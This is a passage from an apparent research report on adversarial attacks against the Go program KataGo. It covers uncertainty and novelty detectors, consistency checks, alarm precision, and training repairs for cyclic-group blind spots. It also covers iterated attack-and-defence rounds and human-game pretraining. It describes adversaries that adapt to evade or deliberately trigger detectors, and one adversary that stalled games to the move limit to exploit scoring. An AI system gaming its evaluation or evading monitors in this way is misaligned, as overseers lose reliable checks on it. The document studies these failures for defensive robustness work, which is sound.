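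### Novelty scores

Another approach measures how much a position differs from the training data, without using the value estimate. The simplest version counts how often the position appears in that data, but beyond the opening almost every Go position has a count of zero.

Random network distillation replaces the count with a prediction error. It starts with a network $g$ whose parameters are random and never change, and trains a second network $\hat g$ to reproduce its outputs on the training positions. The score is

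$$z(s)=\lVert\hat g(s)-g(s)\rVert^2$$

The copy should be accurate on positions similar to those it trained on and less accurate elsewhere. The score does not depend on game results, so wrong labels cannot lower it, although they can lower the score from an ensemble of value networks.

The method's weakness is that it could give a dangerous loop almost the same score as a harmless broken ring. Closing a loop may change only one or two stones, and nothing about a random network makes its output especially sensitive to that change. There seem to be no published tests of this method on cyclic positions.

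An experiment by Oren and colleagues shows how much the choice of similarity measure can matter. They trained versions of AlphaZero to write short programs and rewarded them for trying unfamiliar states. One version counted complete states, including the program text, while another counted only an example's input and output before and after the program ran. Both solved a hard task in far fewer attempts than standard AlphaZero. The second, which could treat different program texts as the same if they had the same effect, found a correct program much earlier than the first. A good novelty score for Go would likewise need to recognise that a loop matters, which the network has not learned.

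### KataGo's predicted error

KataGo already produces an uncertainty estimate. According to KataGo's documentation of its methods, the network learns to predict how far its short-term value estimate will be from what the search concludes over roughly the next six turns. The training target is

$$\Big(\hat v(s_t)-(1-\lambda)\sum_{k\ge0}\lambda^k V_{t+k}\Big)^2$$

where $\hat v(s_t)$ is the short-term value estimate at turn $t$, $V_{t+k}$ is the search's value $k$ turns later, and $\lambda$ is about 5/6 on a full-sized board. The network makes a similar prediction for the score. KataGo's *New Neural Net Architecture!* release notes list both predicted errors among the numbers that the analysis engine reports, so anyone can read them for a given position.

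The search weights each evaluation according to its predicted error, so a position with a high predicted error counts as less than one visit and a position with a low one counts as more. KataGo introduced this in June 2021, together with a change to how widely the search explores. The new version was about 75 Elo points stronger than the previous release, which corresponds to winning about 61% of games against it.

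Wu's observations suggest that the output works well in ordinary play. It is low in calm positions, rises when a fight breaks out and falls when the fight is settled. But a complicated fight can be hard to predict even if training contained thousands like it, so the output does not isolate epistemic uncertainty.

The larger problem is that the target comes from KataGo's own search. If the network and the search both give Black a value of 0.98 for the next several turns, the target is zero, even if Black's position is lost. During a loop trap, this agreement can last until shortly before the capture. The weighting could then make things worse, because a misjudged loop with a predicted error of 0.05 would count about four times as much in the search's average as a correctly judged fight with a predicted error of 0.20. Nobody seems to have published KataGo's predicted errors on cyclic positions,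 although the analysis engine makes them easy to collect.

KataGo also corrects some errors during the search. For each position in the tree, it compares the network's value with the average value of the positions searched after it. It groups these differences by the last two moves and the 5 by 5 area around the latest one, then adjusts later evaluations in the same group. This helps when the same small tactic appears in many branches. But a 6 by 6 loop does not fit in a 5 by 5 area, and the search has no difference to record until it reaches the capture.

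*Uncertainty-Guided Exploration for Efficient AlphaZero Training* finds uncertain positions with a measure called the label change rate. The method starts extra self-play games from these positions during training, and was not designed to flag them during play.

### Carrying uncertainty through the search

A warning about the current position may come too late if the danger lies several moves ahead. Oren and colleagues extended tree search to track uncertainty as well as value. When the search reaches a new position, a separately trained estimator provides the uncertainty of its value. The estimator is trained to estimate the total uncertainty of the steps that follow, with each step's uncertainty coming from visit counts or random network distillation. The search passes both the value and its uncertainty back up the tree. In a game like Go, where the only reward is the final result, the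 uncertainty reaches the top of the tree unchanged.

After $N(a)$ passes through move $a$, the uncertainty of that move is

$$\sigma(a)=\frac1{N(a)}\sum_{i=1}^{N(a)}\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[\nu_i]}$$

where $\nu_i$ is the value returned by pass $i$. The formula averages the standard deviations without shrinking them as the number of passes grows. This is deliberate, because all the evaluations come from the same network and may share an error. A million visits to positions that the network misjudges should not make the program more certain.

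The search then replaces each move's average value $q(a)$ with

$$q(a)+\beta\,\sigma(a)$$

A positive $\beta$ favours uncertain moves, which helps exploration during training, while a negative $\beta$ penalises them for more cautious play. Suppose one move has a value of 0.60 and an uncertainty of 0.50, and another has a value of 0.50 and an uncertainty of 0.05. With $\beta=-0.5$, their scores are 0.35 and 0.475, so the program would choose the second.

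Oren and colleagues proposed negative $\beta$ as a way to reduce overestimation, but tested only the exploring version in their experiments. In Deep Sea, a grid in which a single path leads to the reward, that version solved sizes that standard AlphaZero could not solve in practice. It also learned faster than an otherwise equivalent method that estimated uncertainty without search.

Both test environments had a single agent, so in Go the search would also need a rule for the opponent's moves. A cautious program might assume that the opponent will head for the positions where the program's own estimates are least certain, which is roughly what an adversary does. The method also depends on the estimator used at the end of each pass. If that estimator assigns low uncertainty to a misjudged loop, the search will pass the low estimate back to the root.

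### Consistency checks

Some evaluation errors can be detected without knowing the correct value. If two positions must have the same value and the network evaluates them differently, at least one evaluation is wrong. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) applied this test to Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program. They used 400 search evaluations per position and scored positions on a scale from −1 to 1.

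| Change that should not affect the value | Positions tested | Difference above 0.05 | Difference above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Playing the program's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | Below 0.01% |

Serious failures were rare, but some were extreme. In one position from a master-level game, the program gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move after which its estimate fell to 0%. More search reduced the number of failures slowly, by a factor of between 3 and 6.6 for eight times as many evaluations.

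Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modifies the positions that produce the largest differences. It found up to nine times as many of the largest failures as random sampling did. Random sampling may therefore greatly understate how many inconsistencies an opponent could find.

A Go board has eight orientations, so KataGo could run the first check during play by evaluating the position eight times. This check would probably miss loops, because a faulty way of counting their liberties should fail in much the same way in every orientation. The recommended-move check could also miss them, since KataGo's estimate may barely change from move to move until the trap closes.

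The paired positions described earlier are a consistency check that does catch the error, because opening the loop should not change the value, but it does. However, the tester has to know to vary loops. Fluri and colleagues stress that passing a set of checks does not show that a program is free of mistakes.

### How often an alarm is right

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if the positions it looks for are rare. Suppose 0.1% of positions are off-distribution, and the detector catches 95% of them and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 positions, 100 are off-distribution and the detector catches 95. It also raises 999 false alarms on the other 99,900. The share of alarms that are right is

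$$\frac{95}{95+999}\approx 8.7\%$$

The false-alarm rate and the frequency of unfamiliar positions matter much more here than the last few percentage points of sensitivity. The next table holds sensitivity at 95% and varies the other two.

| Share of positions that are off-distribution | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms | 0.01% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.016% | 1.5% | 13% | 60% |
| 0.1% | 8.7% | 49% | 90% |
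| 10% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |

The first row uses the earlier illustration of a loop that appears in one game in a thousand and lasts 40 moves. The last row is closer to games against an adversary that builds loops on purpose. The same alarm is therefore much more likely to be correct against an opponent who may be attacking the program than in ordinary play.

Designers often set the detector's threshold to give a false-alarm rate of 1%, so that rate is a natural starting point. *Beyond Penalization* (2026), which describes a detector for offline reinforcement learning, sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of scores on familiar data, so about 1% of familiar cases raise an alarm. At that rate, a game of 125 moves would average 1.25 false alarms.

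Catching 95% of unfamiliar cases at that threshold is much harder. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar positions both followed bell curves of equal width, this would require an AUROC of about 0.9975. At the benchmark's best average of 0.874, a detector that caught 95% of unfamiliar cases would also raise false alarms on about half of the familiar ones. Real scores may not follow bell curves, but the gap in AUROC is large enough to make the example above optimistic for present methods.

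### What an alarm should trigger

The number of false alarms a program can tolerate depends on how it responds to them. Extra search is the mildest response. Suppose KataGo normally uses 1,600 visits and switches to 500,000 after an alarm. At the example's alarm rate of about 1.1% of positions, its average search effort would rise by a factor of 4.4, compared with 312 if it used 500,000 visits on every move.

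That much search was enough to find eight of the ten missed escapes described earlier, but the alarm would have had to go off at exactly that stage. Extra search is an easy first step, but it won't stop a determined attack, since the adversary still won most of its games at 10 million visits.

The program could instead play a safer move. This may do little harm in Go, because KataGo is usually far ahead when the trap forms and can give up several points and still win. Needless defensive moves sometimes saved even the weakest KataGo network. But a program that wrongly evaluates its group as safe cannot use that evaluation to choose a defence. It would need a separate rule, such as connecting the threatened group to one that is certainly alive, or the cautious form of tree search.

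The robot experiments allow a rough calculation of when a drastic response pays off. Gleave and colleagues gave the runner a fixed, false reading of the blocker's position, so that it could no longer react to what the blocker did. Its losses to the adversary fell from 86% to 1%, but its losses to a normal blocker rose from 47% to 78%. If a share $x$ of alarms are right, switching to this version at the start of a game helps when

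$$0.85\,x>0.31\,(1-x)$$

which means that $x$ must be above about 27%. If only 8.7% of alarms were right, switching would cost about 21 extra losses per hundred alarms. This response has no equivalent in Go anyway, since a player who ignores the opponent's stones cannot play.

Human review is worthwhile when a person can judge the position better than the program can, and people often can with loops. It suits analysing a game afterwards or testing a program before release. If 8.7% of the positions reviewed are real cases, a reviewer would look at about eleven or twelve positions to find each one. An expert could manage that, but the work is tedious enough that they could miss real cases. Human review is not an option in a live game played on a clock and under rules that forbid outside help.

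### Opponents that adapt to the detector

These calculations assume that the opponent ignores the detector. An adversary that can train over many games against the program with its detector switched on would learn to win while keeping the detector's score below the threshold, if such a strategy exists. When Wang and colleagues blocked the pass attack, new adversaries found other ways to win.

A detector could still make the attack harder by ruling out the easiest strategies. In sumo, the robot adversary could not lie down, because falling over loses the game. It learned to kneel in the middle of the ring instead, and beat only one of three victims more often than the best normal opponent did. A well-placed detector might restrict an adversary similarly, but nobody appears to have tested this by training a Go adversary against a victim that has one.

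The opponent can also set off alarms on purpose. A few strange but harmless moves might make the program spend most of its time on deep searches or give up points on needless defence. Capping the total time and points the program can lose to alarms would limit the damage, but an opponent could then use up the allowance before starting the real attack.

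## Adding the missing positions to training

An alarm during play doesn't correct the network's value estimates. To correct them, the network has to train on the positions it misjudges, which ordinary self-play rarely produces. Seeding supplies them by starting some self-play games from chosen positions instead of the normal opening position.

Long before AlphaZero, Epstein (1994), in *Toward an Ideal Trainer*, found that leading a program repeatedly along the same restricted paths, even expert ones, prepared it poorly for the variety it would meet later. The results favoured broad experience, with play at many levels, and trainers can add that variety deliberately if the game does not provide it. A mix of expert guidance and the program's own practice worked particularly well. Seeding is similar because a person picks the position and the program plays it out.

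### How seeding works

Two copies of the program play on from the seeded position, and the network learns from the game as it would from any other, without being given the best move or the correct value. *KataGo 1.9.0 released!* (Wu, writing as lightvector, 2021) describes adding game files to KataGo's training every month or so. If KataGo overlooks a good move in a position but evaluates it as good after playing it out, the network learns the move.

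Starting self-play games from the missing positions does not by itself correct a mistake that both copies of the network keep making. KataGo therefore also uses "hint" positions, in which the search must examine a particular unexpected move more deeply.

If seeded games supply a share $\epsilon$ of the training data, and a kind of position $K$ makes up a share $q(K)$ of the data from those games, its new share of the whole is

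$$d'(K)=(1-\epsilon)\,d(K)+\epsilon\,q(K)$$

Suppose $K$ makes up 0.001% of ordinary data and half the data from seeded games. If seeded games supply 0.1% of all the data, $K$'s share rises to about 0.051%, roughly 50 times as much. A small amount of seeding can therefore greatly increase the share of a rare kind of position. Seeded games usually make up a smaller share of the data than of the games, because they start with part of the board filled and end sooner.

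In 2019, KataGo's developers trained it for a week on problem 120 in the 18th-century collection *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a famous Go problem that all modern programs had failed. According to Jane Street, they started half the training games from the problem and soon raised this to about 70%, with most of those games starting partway through known variations. They kept the other 30% ordinary so that KataGo would not forget how to play normal Go. KataGo rediscovered most of the surprising tactics that people had found, though it found one of the strangest moves only in the last few days. It also suggested improvements to the best known solution, but it was still badly over- or underconfident in a few variations.

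The Flying Dagger opening needed a smaller share of added positions. KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets* describes networks for which human games and other outside sources provided 5% to 10% of the starting or hint positions. The developers hoped that these networks played the opening much better, but warned that they might be slightly weaker against earlier versions, perhaps because they also had to learn shapes that rarely came up in those games. The release notes said it "remains to be tested" whether the networks did better against other kinds of opponent.

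### KataGo's repair of cyclic groups

Seeding for cyclic groups began in December 2022 with 0.08% of self-play games, which would be about 330 games a week at KataGo's November 2026 rate of about 408,000. Wu wrote the first positions by hand, based on the adversary's strategy, and included the safe and unsafe loops mentioned earlier. As online players found more configurations, Wu added them, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

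Wu posted the early learning curves and a publicly downloadable set of test positions in *Potential rank inflation on OGS*. The policy improved before the value estimates did, although one group of positions was harder for it than another. In positions where the cyclic group should live, the estimates of its owner's winning chances should all have been above 90%, but they were still "all over the place".

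It makes sense that the policy would learn faster, because in many fights the same point is critical whether or not the attack works. A network can therefore learn where to play before it learns who wins. One contributor to the thread recognised this from practising Go problems, where it is often obvious which first move would kill a group if any move could.

Many of the value curves also dipped partway through training. Wu suggested that the network had over-learned that cyclic groups die, when many of them should live, and that further training might reverse this. To see how such a dip could arise, suppose that 80% of the loops in the seeded games die (an invented figure), and that the labels are −1 for a loss and 1 for a win. A network that cannot yet tell safe loops from unsafe ones does best by giving every loop the average value, $0.2-0.8=-0.6$, which badly underrates the ones that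 live. A training set therefore needs contrasting examples, because if they all had the same result, the network could fit them without learning what makes a loop safe.

The repair had clearly started to work by early 2023. Another contributor said KataGo now needed about 5,000 visits to correct itself in positions where it had once needed millions or had never corrected itself at all. It still had a partial blind spot when the group had many liberties left.

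### Attacks on the repaired networks

The original adversary won every game against the unrepaired KataGo when KataGo did not search. *Early adversarial training*, a page by the attack researchers, reports that the adversary lost 1,882 of 2,000 games under the same conditions against a network from May 2023, after five months of seeding. The repair stopped the known attack almost completely, but it took several hundred million training steps.

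The researchers then trained the adversary further against the repaired networks. After 168 million more steps, it won 188 of 400 games (47%) when KataGo used 4,096 visits. At 100,000 visits it won 7 of 40, consistent with a true rate of about 7% to 33%. The adversary still captured loops, but now built them at the centre of one side of the board instead of in the corner.

The table shows how the contest continued. Each compute share compares all the computation used to train the adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, with that used to train its victim. The adversaries used 600 visits per move throughout.

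| KataGo network | Adversary | Compute share | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the repair | Original | 10% | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Original, retrained | 13% | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | Continuous | 13% | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Continuous | 13% | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | Big | 9% | 4,096 | 75% |
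| May 2024 | Big | 9% | 65,536 | 56% |

These figures come from Tseng and colleagues. They put the original adversary's share at 10%, rather than the earlier 14%, because their estimate of KataGo's training compute is higher.

By December 2023, KataGo had trained on cyclic positions for a year. The gift adversary started from an early version of the original adversary that did not yet rely on loops, and it found the superko weakness described earlier. The continuous adversary started from the retrained adversary, and the researchers kept switching its victim to the latest KataGo network during training. It built almost the same shape inside the loop every time. Tseng and colleagues suspect that seeding had left fewer ways to attack, so an adversary had to specialise.

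In February 2024, Wu added positions from both adversaries to KataGo's training. By May, the continuous adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits. KataGo learned to resist the continuous adversary faster than it had learned to resist the original one.

The big adversary, named for its larger, oblong loops, then beat the May 2024 network. It also started from the retrained adversary, and its additional training took 293 processor-days, or 0.7% of the computation used to train its victim. Its win rate was still rising when the researchers stopped training it.

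The big adversary also did better than the continuous one against the December 2023 network, winning 35% of games at 65,536 visits compared with 27%, even though the continuous adversary had trained on that series of networks for almost four times as long. The December network was therefore more exploitable than the 27% suggested, and the higher figures for May 2024 do not show that KataGo had become easier to beat.

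Pelrine could still beat the repaired KataGo by hand, but not as easily as before. *Positional adversarial training*, another of the researchers' pages, reports that it took more than 20 attempts to make the continuous attack work against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. Pelrine had to arrange the board so that KataGo's last chances to save the loop coincided with a valuable capture elsewhere. The big attack was much easier to learn, and worked against the same network at 4,096 visits after only two failures.

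### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-picked positions can only cover attacks that someone has already thought of. Tseng and colleagues therefore tried repeated adversarial training, starting with the unrepaired June 2022 network as the victim and the original adversary. In each round, the victim first learned to beat the current adversary, which stayed fixed, and then the adversary trained against the improved victim.

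During the victim's turn to train, 18% of its games were against the adversary and the rest were ordinary self-play. In the games against the adversary, the victim learned only from its own moves, so those games supplied about 10% of its data. In preliminary tests, using 20% or more adversary data often made the network much weaker at ordinary Go, while using 5% or less slowed its progress against the adversary.

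In every round, the victim quickly learned to win more than 95% of games at 256 visits, but it rarely reached 100% and remained vulnerable when it searched very little. In the first round, its win rate levelled off after 14 processor-days, and another 47 days of training did not raise it to 100%.

The adversaries responded with variations on the same attack. The first put a small living group inside the loop, and the second a very large one. The adversaries in rounds four to six let the victim invade their territory and cut off a group near the edge. The next two built kos into the inner group, and the ninth converged on a small diamond. A person who knows how to stop one variation can stop them all, usually by capturing the inner group first, but the victims had to learn each one separately.

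Tseng and colleagues tested the final victim against the ninth adversary, which it had not trained against, and against two new adversaries trained separately from the nine rounds. *Iterated adversarial training*, the researchers' page on the experiment, includes sample games from all three.

| Adversary | Compute share | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth | 26% | 4,096 | 59% |
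| Ninth | 26% | 65,536 | 42% |
| Atari | 5% | 512 | 81% |
| Atari | 5% | 4,096 | 4% |
| Stall | 9% | 512 | 91% |
| Stall | 9% | 4,096 | 5% |

The atari adversary, which leaves many of its own stones open to immediate capture, started from the early version that did not yet rely on loops, but it still learned to attack them. The stall adversary started from the original cyclic adversary and passes on its first few moves. Both attacks mostly failed when the victim searched more deeply. The ninth adversary's attack did not, even though that adversary had never trained against a victim using more than 512 visits.

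The final victim was also about 115 Elo points weaker than the June 2022 network it had started from, losing 66% of their games when both used 4,096 visits. The games against adversaries may not be the only reason, because the researchers had also switched off several of KataGo's training features, including handicap games and varied openings, to simplify the experiment.

### Why repairs generalise poorly

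One possible reason is that cyclic fights come in too many kinds for any single insight to handle. In the OGS thread, Wu pointed out that a loop changes which local shapes count as eyes. The network therefore has to relearn what many familiar shapes mean and how they affect a fight. Some loops also lead to unusual forms of seki, depending on the size of each group's eyes and which liberties the groups share.

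Wu offered this as one possibility among several. Many of the learning curves rose and fell together, so the network might have been revising a few general concepts after all. Wu also compared KataGo to an amateur who practises a type of problem and then plays several hundred games in which it never comes up. The amateur may fail to recognise it when it appears in the next game, yet still solve the original problem. With only a few tenths of a percent of games devoted to loops, KataGo might need more practice before it recognises them consistently.

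The nine rounds support the idea that there are many separate cases to learn, since variations that look minor to people kept defeating a victim that had learned the previous ones. Too little practice cannot fully explain these defeats, because 18% of the training games were against an adversary that relied on loops. However, those games covered only one adversary's way of playing at a time, so they do not show what the same amount of training on a much wider range of loops would achieve.

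Learning to stop a fixed attack takes little compute. Training the fourth adversary took 1,195 processor-days, and the victim needed only 12 to learn to beat it. Over all nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 processor-days and training the victim took 282, about one eighteenth as much. Tseng and colleagues conclude that training against a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program. But someone has to find those attacks first, so the defender also needs a way to produce varied adversaries with less compute.

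Attacks have become harder in some respects. The original adversary took 2,223 processor-days to train and won 72% of games at 10 million visits. The big adversary took 3,671 in total and won 56% at 65,536 visits. The atari adversary learned to beat the final victim at 256 visits sooner than the original had learned to beat the unrepaired network, but its progress stalled at higher visit counts. The repairs therefore seem to have made it harder to beat a program that searches deeply. They have added much less to the computation needed to attack one that searches little, or to adapt an existing adversary.

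### Choosing starting positions automatically

Choosing starting positions by hand requires knowing which ones are missing. Go-Exploit (Trudeau and Bowling, 2023) instead collects positions from the program's own games or search trees and starts some new games from randomly chosen ones. It learned faster than standard AlphaZero in Connect Four and 9 by 9 Go.

Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, choose positions the program has recently misjudged. They score a position $s_t$ by its regret, the average squared gap between the search's values and the game's result $z$ from that point to the end:

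$$\mathcal R(s_t)=\frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{i=t}^{T}\big(V(s_i)-z\big)^2$$

Here $V(s_i)$ is the search's value for the move it chose at turn $i$, and $T$ is the last turn. An extra output of the network is trained to rank positions by regret, so the method can also pick highly ranked positions that appeared in the search tree but never in a game. About half the training games start from a small store of high-regret positions. The program returns to each one until its regret falls and a position with higher regret replaces it.

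This method beat standard AlphaZero by an average of 77 Elo points and Go-Exploit by an average of 89 across 9 by 9 Go, 10 by 10 Othello and 11 by 11 Hex. It also improved a 9 by 9 Go network that had nearly stopped learning, raising its win rate against a KataGo network of similar size from 69.3% to 78.2%. The other two methods made no meaningful difference to that network.

Tsai and colleagues measured ordinary playing strength, not resistance to adversaries. Their method would probably miss a blind spot that both copies share. If the search gives Black a value of 0.98 throughout, the regret is only 0.0004 when White misses the capture and Black wins, but about 3.9 when White finds it. The method could therefore flag a mistake that self-play occasionally exposes, but someone still has to supply the positions that self-play never reaches or where it never punishes the mistake.

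### How to judge a repair

Testers should group the loops by features such as the shape inside, their place on the board or the presence of a ko, and keep some groups entirely out of training to use as the test set. If they split the loops at random instead, nearly identical positions end up in both the training and test sets, and a network can pass by recognising positions it has practised. As in the earlier tests, each group needs both safe and unsafe loops.

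The tester should also train new adversaries against the repaired network, since beating the old adversary shows only that the network has learned to stop a known attack. If one new adversary fails, that is only weak evidence that the network is robust. The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against their own victims, but the ninth adversary beat all three victims, even when they searched deeply. Training can also stall for a long time before a breakthrough, as it did for the original adversary. Starting several adversaries from different points reduces the risk that all of them get stuck.

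It also helps to check what the adversary has learned. At one stage, the gift adversary dragged out 59% of games with long ko fights until they reached the 900-move limit, where the training software scored the board as it stood. The adversary gave up the tactic only after the researchers counted such games as worse than any normal loss.

A win rate means little without the computation behind it. Tseng and colleagues propose measuring robustness by the cheapest successful attack. For a victim $\pi$ and a target win rate $w$, this is

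$$C_w(\pi)=\min\{\text{training compute of }\sigma : \sigma\text{ wins at least a share } w \text{ of games against }\pi\}$$

where the adversary $\sigma$ may use no more computation per move than the victim. Nobody can try every possible attack, so an experiment gives only an upper limit on this cost. At a win rate of 50%, the limit is never more than the cost of training the victim, because a copy of the victim would win half its games. The May 2024 network lost 56% of its games to an adversary with 9% of its training computation, so its robustness was far below that limit. The report should give the additional computation separately when an adversary starts from an older one, and results for several levels of search, since the atari adversary looks formidable at 512 visits and almost harmless at 4,096.

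Finally, the repaired network should play ordinary games against the version before the repair, to check whether it lost strength. The nine-round victim would have looked like a partial success if the researchers had reported only its results against adversaries. More varied training doesn't always reduce strength. KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* describes a network that trained for several months on 9x9 games from many different starting positions and became much stronger than the main networks at that size. Specialising in one board size probably accounts for some of that gain.

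### KataGo in late 2026

KataGo has changed a lot since these tests. Larger convolutional networks appeared in May 2024, but Tseng and colleagues did not attack them because their modified software would have needed further work. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, training to correct blind spots continued through 2025, and a popular network fine-tuned privately in 2024 might lack some of the later corrections.

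KataGo's first official release with transformer support came out on 29 July 2026, shortly before self-play began switching to transformers. KataGo's developers describe them as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models, and said in September that fixing some training problems should make them even stronger. By November, the strongest network with a reliable rating was a transformer.

No one appears to have published a test of these transformers against a cyclic adversary, or on the paired positions with open and closed loops. KataGo's ratings don't measure performance on either, because they come from games between its own networks. The vision transformer that failed in 2024 had never trained on seeded loops. The new networks combine a transformer design with years of such training, so they may do considerably better.

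Researchers could first run Wu's downloadable test positions through the new networks and play the existing adversaries against them, which would take little compute. A good result would show only that the known attacks no longer work, so researchers would then need to train a new adversary. The big adversary took 293 processor-days of additional training, which gives a rough idea of the compute needed, although a slower victim or a more successful repair would raise it.

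## Whether starting from human games widens coverage

For seeding to work, someone has to supply the missing positions. Collections of human games seem an obvious source, because no self-play program chose the moves in most of them. A developer can first train a network to predict the moves and results of human games, a stage called supervised pretraining, and then switch to self-play. This fills a gap only if the human games contain positions that self-play lacks, the network learns to judge them, and it retains that knowledge through the later self-play.

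### What human records contain

People play in many styles and at many levels. Games in which strong players punish the mistakes of weaker ones show what happens when only one side departs from good play. Cui and Du proved that learning an equilibrium safely requires data on such one-sided departures. Games between copies of a strong program contain few of them.

Self-play misses some positions that people reach. According to the project's documentation, outside data noticeably improves KataGo's analysis of situations that occur in human games but not in self-play. The documentation mentions only mild benefits against some opponents.

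Recent human games may add less coverage, because people now learn from programs. KataGo has a network that predicts how professionals would have played in a given year. KataGo's developer noted in the release thread *KataGo v1.15.x* that the network's predictions for one early corner invasion shift sharply around 2017 and 2018, when the first AlphaZero-style programs appeared.

Large loops are rare in human games too. *Joe's Go Database* has 515,749 training games by professionals and top amateurs. About 500 of them would contain a large loop at Wu's upper estimate of 0.1%, but only about 47 at the rough professional rate of one in 11,000.

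By the same formula as for seeding, mixing human games into self-play data can add few positions of a kind $K$ that is rare in both. If $K$ is equally common in both sources, its share does not change. If $K$ is ten times as common in human games and they make up 10% of the data, its share increases by a factor of 1.9. To match the fifty-fold increase in the seeding example with the same 10% mix, $K$ would have to be about 490 times as common in human games as in self-play.

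### Learning from the records

Even positions that are common in human games can be hard for a network to learn. Ju and colleagues trained their two networks only on human games and tested them on ladders as well as loops. In a ladder, one player chases a group across the board in a zigzag, threatening to capture it at every step. The group usually dies if it runs into the edge and escapes if it reaches a friendly stone.

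The researchers collected 1,655,000 ladders from their million Tygem games, with equal numbers of escapes and captures. They froze each network and trained a small extra output to predict whether the group would escape. On a separate set of 166,500 ladders, the convolutional network was right 59% of the time and the partly transformer-based one 80%. Uncertain answers counted as wrong, so the 59% is not directly comparable to the 50% expected from random guessing.

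Ladders were common in the training games, but the convolutional network still learned little about how they end. This may be partly because strong players foresee the result and do not play out a losing ladder, so the game records include their decision but not the moves that would explain it.

The same two networks did badly on loops, as described earlier, so pretraining on ordinary human games is not enough to teach a network about loops, at least at this size.

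### AlphaGo and the fourth game against Lee Sedol

AlphaGo, which beat the professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, was the best-known program to start from human games. DeepMind trained AlphaGo's first policy network on about 29 million positions from games between strong amateurs on the KGS server, then improved a copy of it through about a day of self-play (roughly 1.3 million games). The copy won more than 80% of its games against the original.

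The value network learned poorly from human games because it memorised their results. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on but 0.37 on others. DeepMind therefore generated 30 million new games and took one position from each. Each game used the human-trained policy up to a random point, then one random legal move, then the self-play policy to the end. After training on these positions, the network's error was almost the same on the training data (0.226) as on other data (0.234).

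AlphaGo's value network thus trained on positions from games that began with human-like moves, but the label for each position was the result of self-play. If both sides overlooked that a loop of stones could be captured, the label would have been wrong, as in later programs.

In matches, AlphaGo's search used the policy trained on human moves because the search worked better with it than with the stronger self-play policy. DeepMind explained that people consider a varied set of promising moves, while self-play concentrates on the single best one. This is good evidence that human data widened the range of moves the search examined. It is weaker evidence about the value estimates, because a separate network produced them.

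AlphaGo still had a blind spot in the fourth game. It had given Lee's 78th move, a wedge in the centre of the board, a probability of less than one in 10,000. When AlphaGo replied with a mistake, it estimated its chance of winning at about 70%. That estimate fell sharply only around move 87, and AlphaGo resigned after move 180.

Human pretraining did not prevent the error, but one game is not enough to tell whether the human records lacked such fights, the network had failed to learn from them, or self-play had weakened what it learned. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, later said that fixing such a weakness was unlike fixing a bug in a traditional program. DeepMind did not rely on ordinary self-play to fix this one.

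AlphaGo Master, which beat the world's top player, Ke Jie, in 2017, had a weaker connection to human games. Okun, who reported from that match for the American Go Association, wrote that both of Master's networks trained on self-play games by earlier versions, and DeepMind (2017) described AlphaGo as having become "its own teacher". According to a later DeepMind account, Master's training also began with supervised learning from human games, so it is unclear how much it learned from them directly.

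### AlphaGo Zero and the loss of human habits

Scientific American's *AI versus AI* reports that AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games, beat an earlier AlphaGo in all 100 games they played. That result does not isolate the effect of human data, because the programs also had different networks and search methods.

DeepMind made a fairer comparison by training a network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture on human games alone. This network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours of training. The researchers suggested that AlphaGo Zero might be learning a strategy "qualitatively different to human play" (quoted in Engelking, 2017, *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete*).

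AlphaGo Zero also became better at predicting who would win professional games, which suggests that self-play covers ordinary human positions well. But its average error on those games would have barely changed if it had misjudged every large loop. The experiment compared a network trained only on human games with one trained only by self-play. It did not include a network that started from human games and then spent the same time on self-play, which is what the proposal requires.

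Later self-play may well erase some of what a network learns from human games. If a program like KataGo, which trains on a moving window of recent positions, started from human games, self-play would eventually push them all out of the window. Training would then no longer reinforce what the network had learned about positions that don't come up in self-play.

In an extreme example, KataGo's developers warn that their specialised 9 by 9 network will have lost the ability to evaluate other board sizes accurately. The shift from human games to self-play is much smaller, so the loss would probably be smaller too, but nobody seems to have measured it.

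A program's accuracy at predicting human moves is also a poor guide to how much it is still learning. Facebook AI (2019) found that ELF OpenGo's ability to predict professionals' moves levelled off in the first tenth of training, while its strength kept rising. To find out whether pretraining has a lasting effect, a researcher would have to test the program on rare positions throughout training.

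### AlphaStar

A developer can avoid some of this forgetting by using human games throughout training. DeepMind did this with AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft II, a video game in which players build armies and see only part of the map.

AlphaStar first learned from 971,000 replays of human games. It then trained against a large pool of agents, with a penalty for moving too far from the human-trained policy. DeepMind also took strategies from human replays, such as the order in which a player constructed buildings, and rewarded AlphaStar for following them. Some agents in the pool trained specifically to find weaknesses and periodically restarted from the human-trained network.

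By late 2019, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players, and DeepMind's tests showed that it was much weaker without human data. The tests are strong evidence that human games help in StarCraft, where many useful strategies are hard to discover through self-play alone. But they mainly measured playing strength, and a program can become much stronger by learning common strategies while still misjudging rare situations.

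In an earlier exhibition match, in January 2019, the professional player Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, beat a version of AlphaStar by repeatedly threatening its base with the same small force. AlphaStar kept bringing its main army back to defend, which gave Komincz time to build a stronger one. That version had also started from human replays, though it had trained for only about a week and had a new, more restrictive view of the game.

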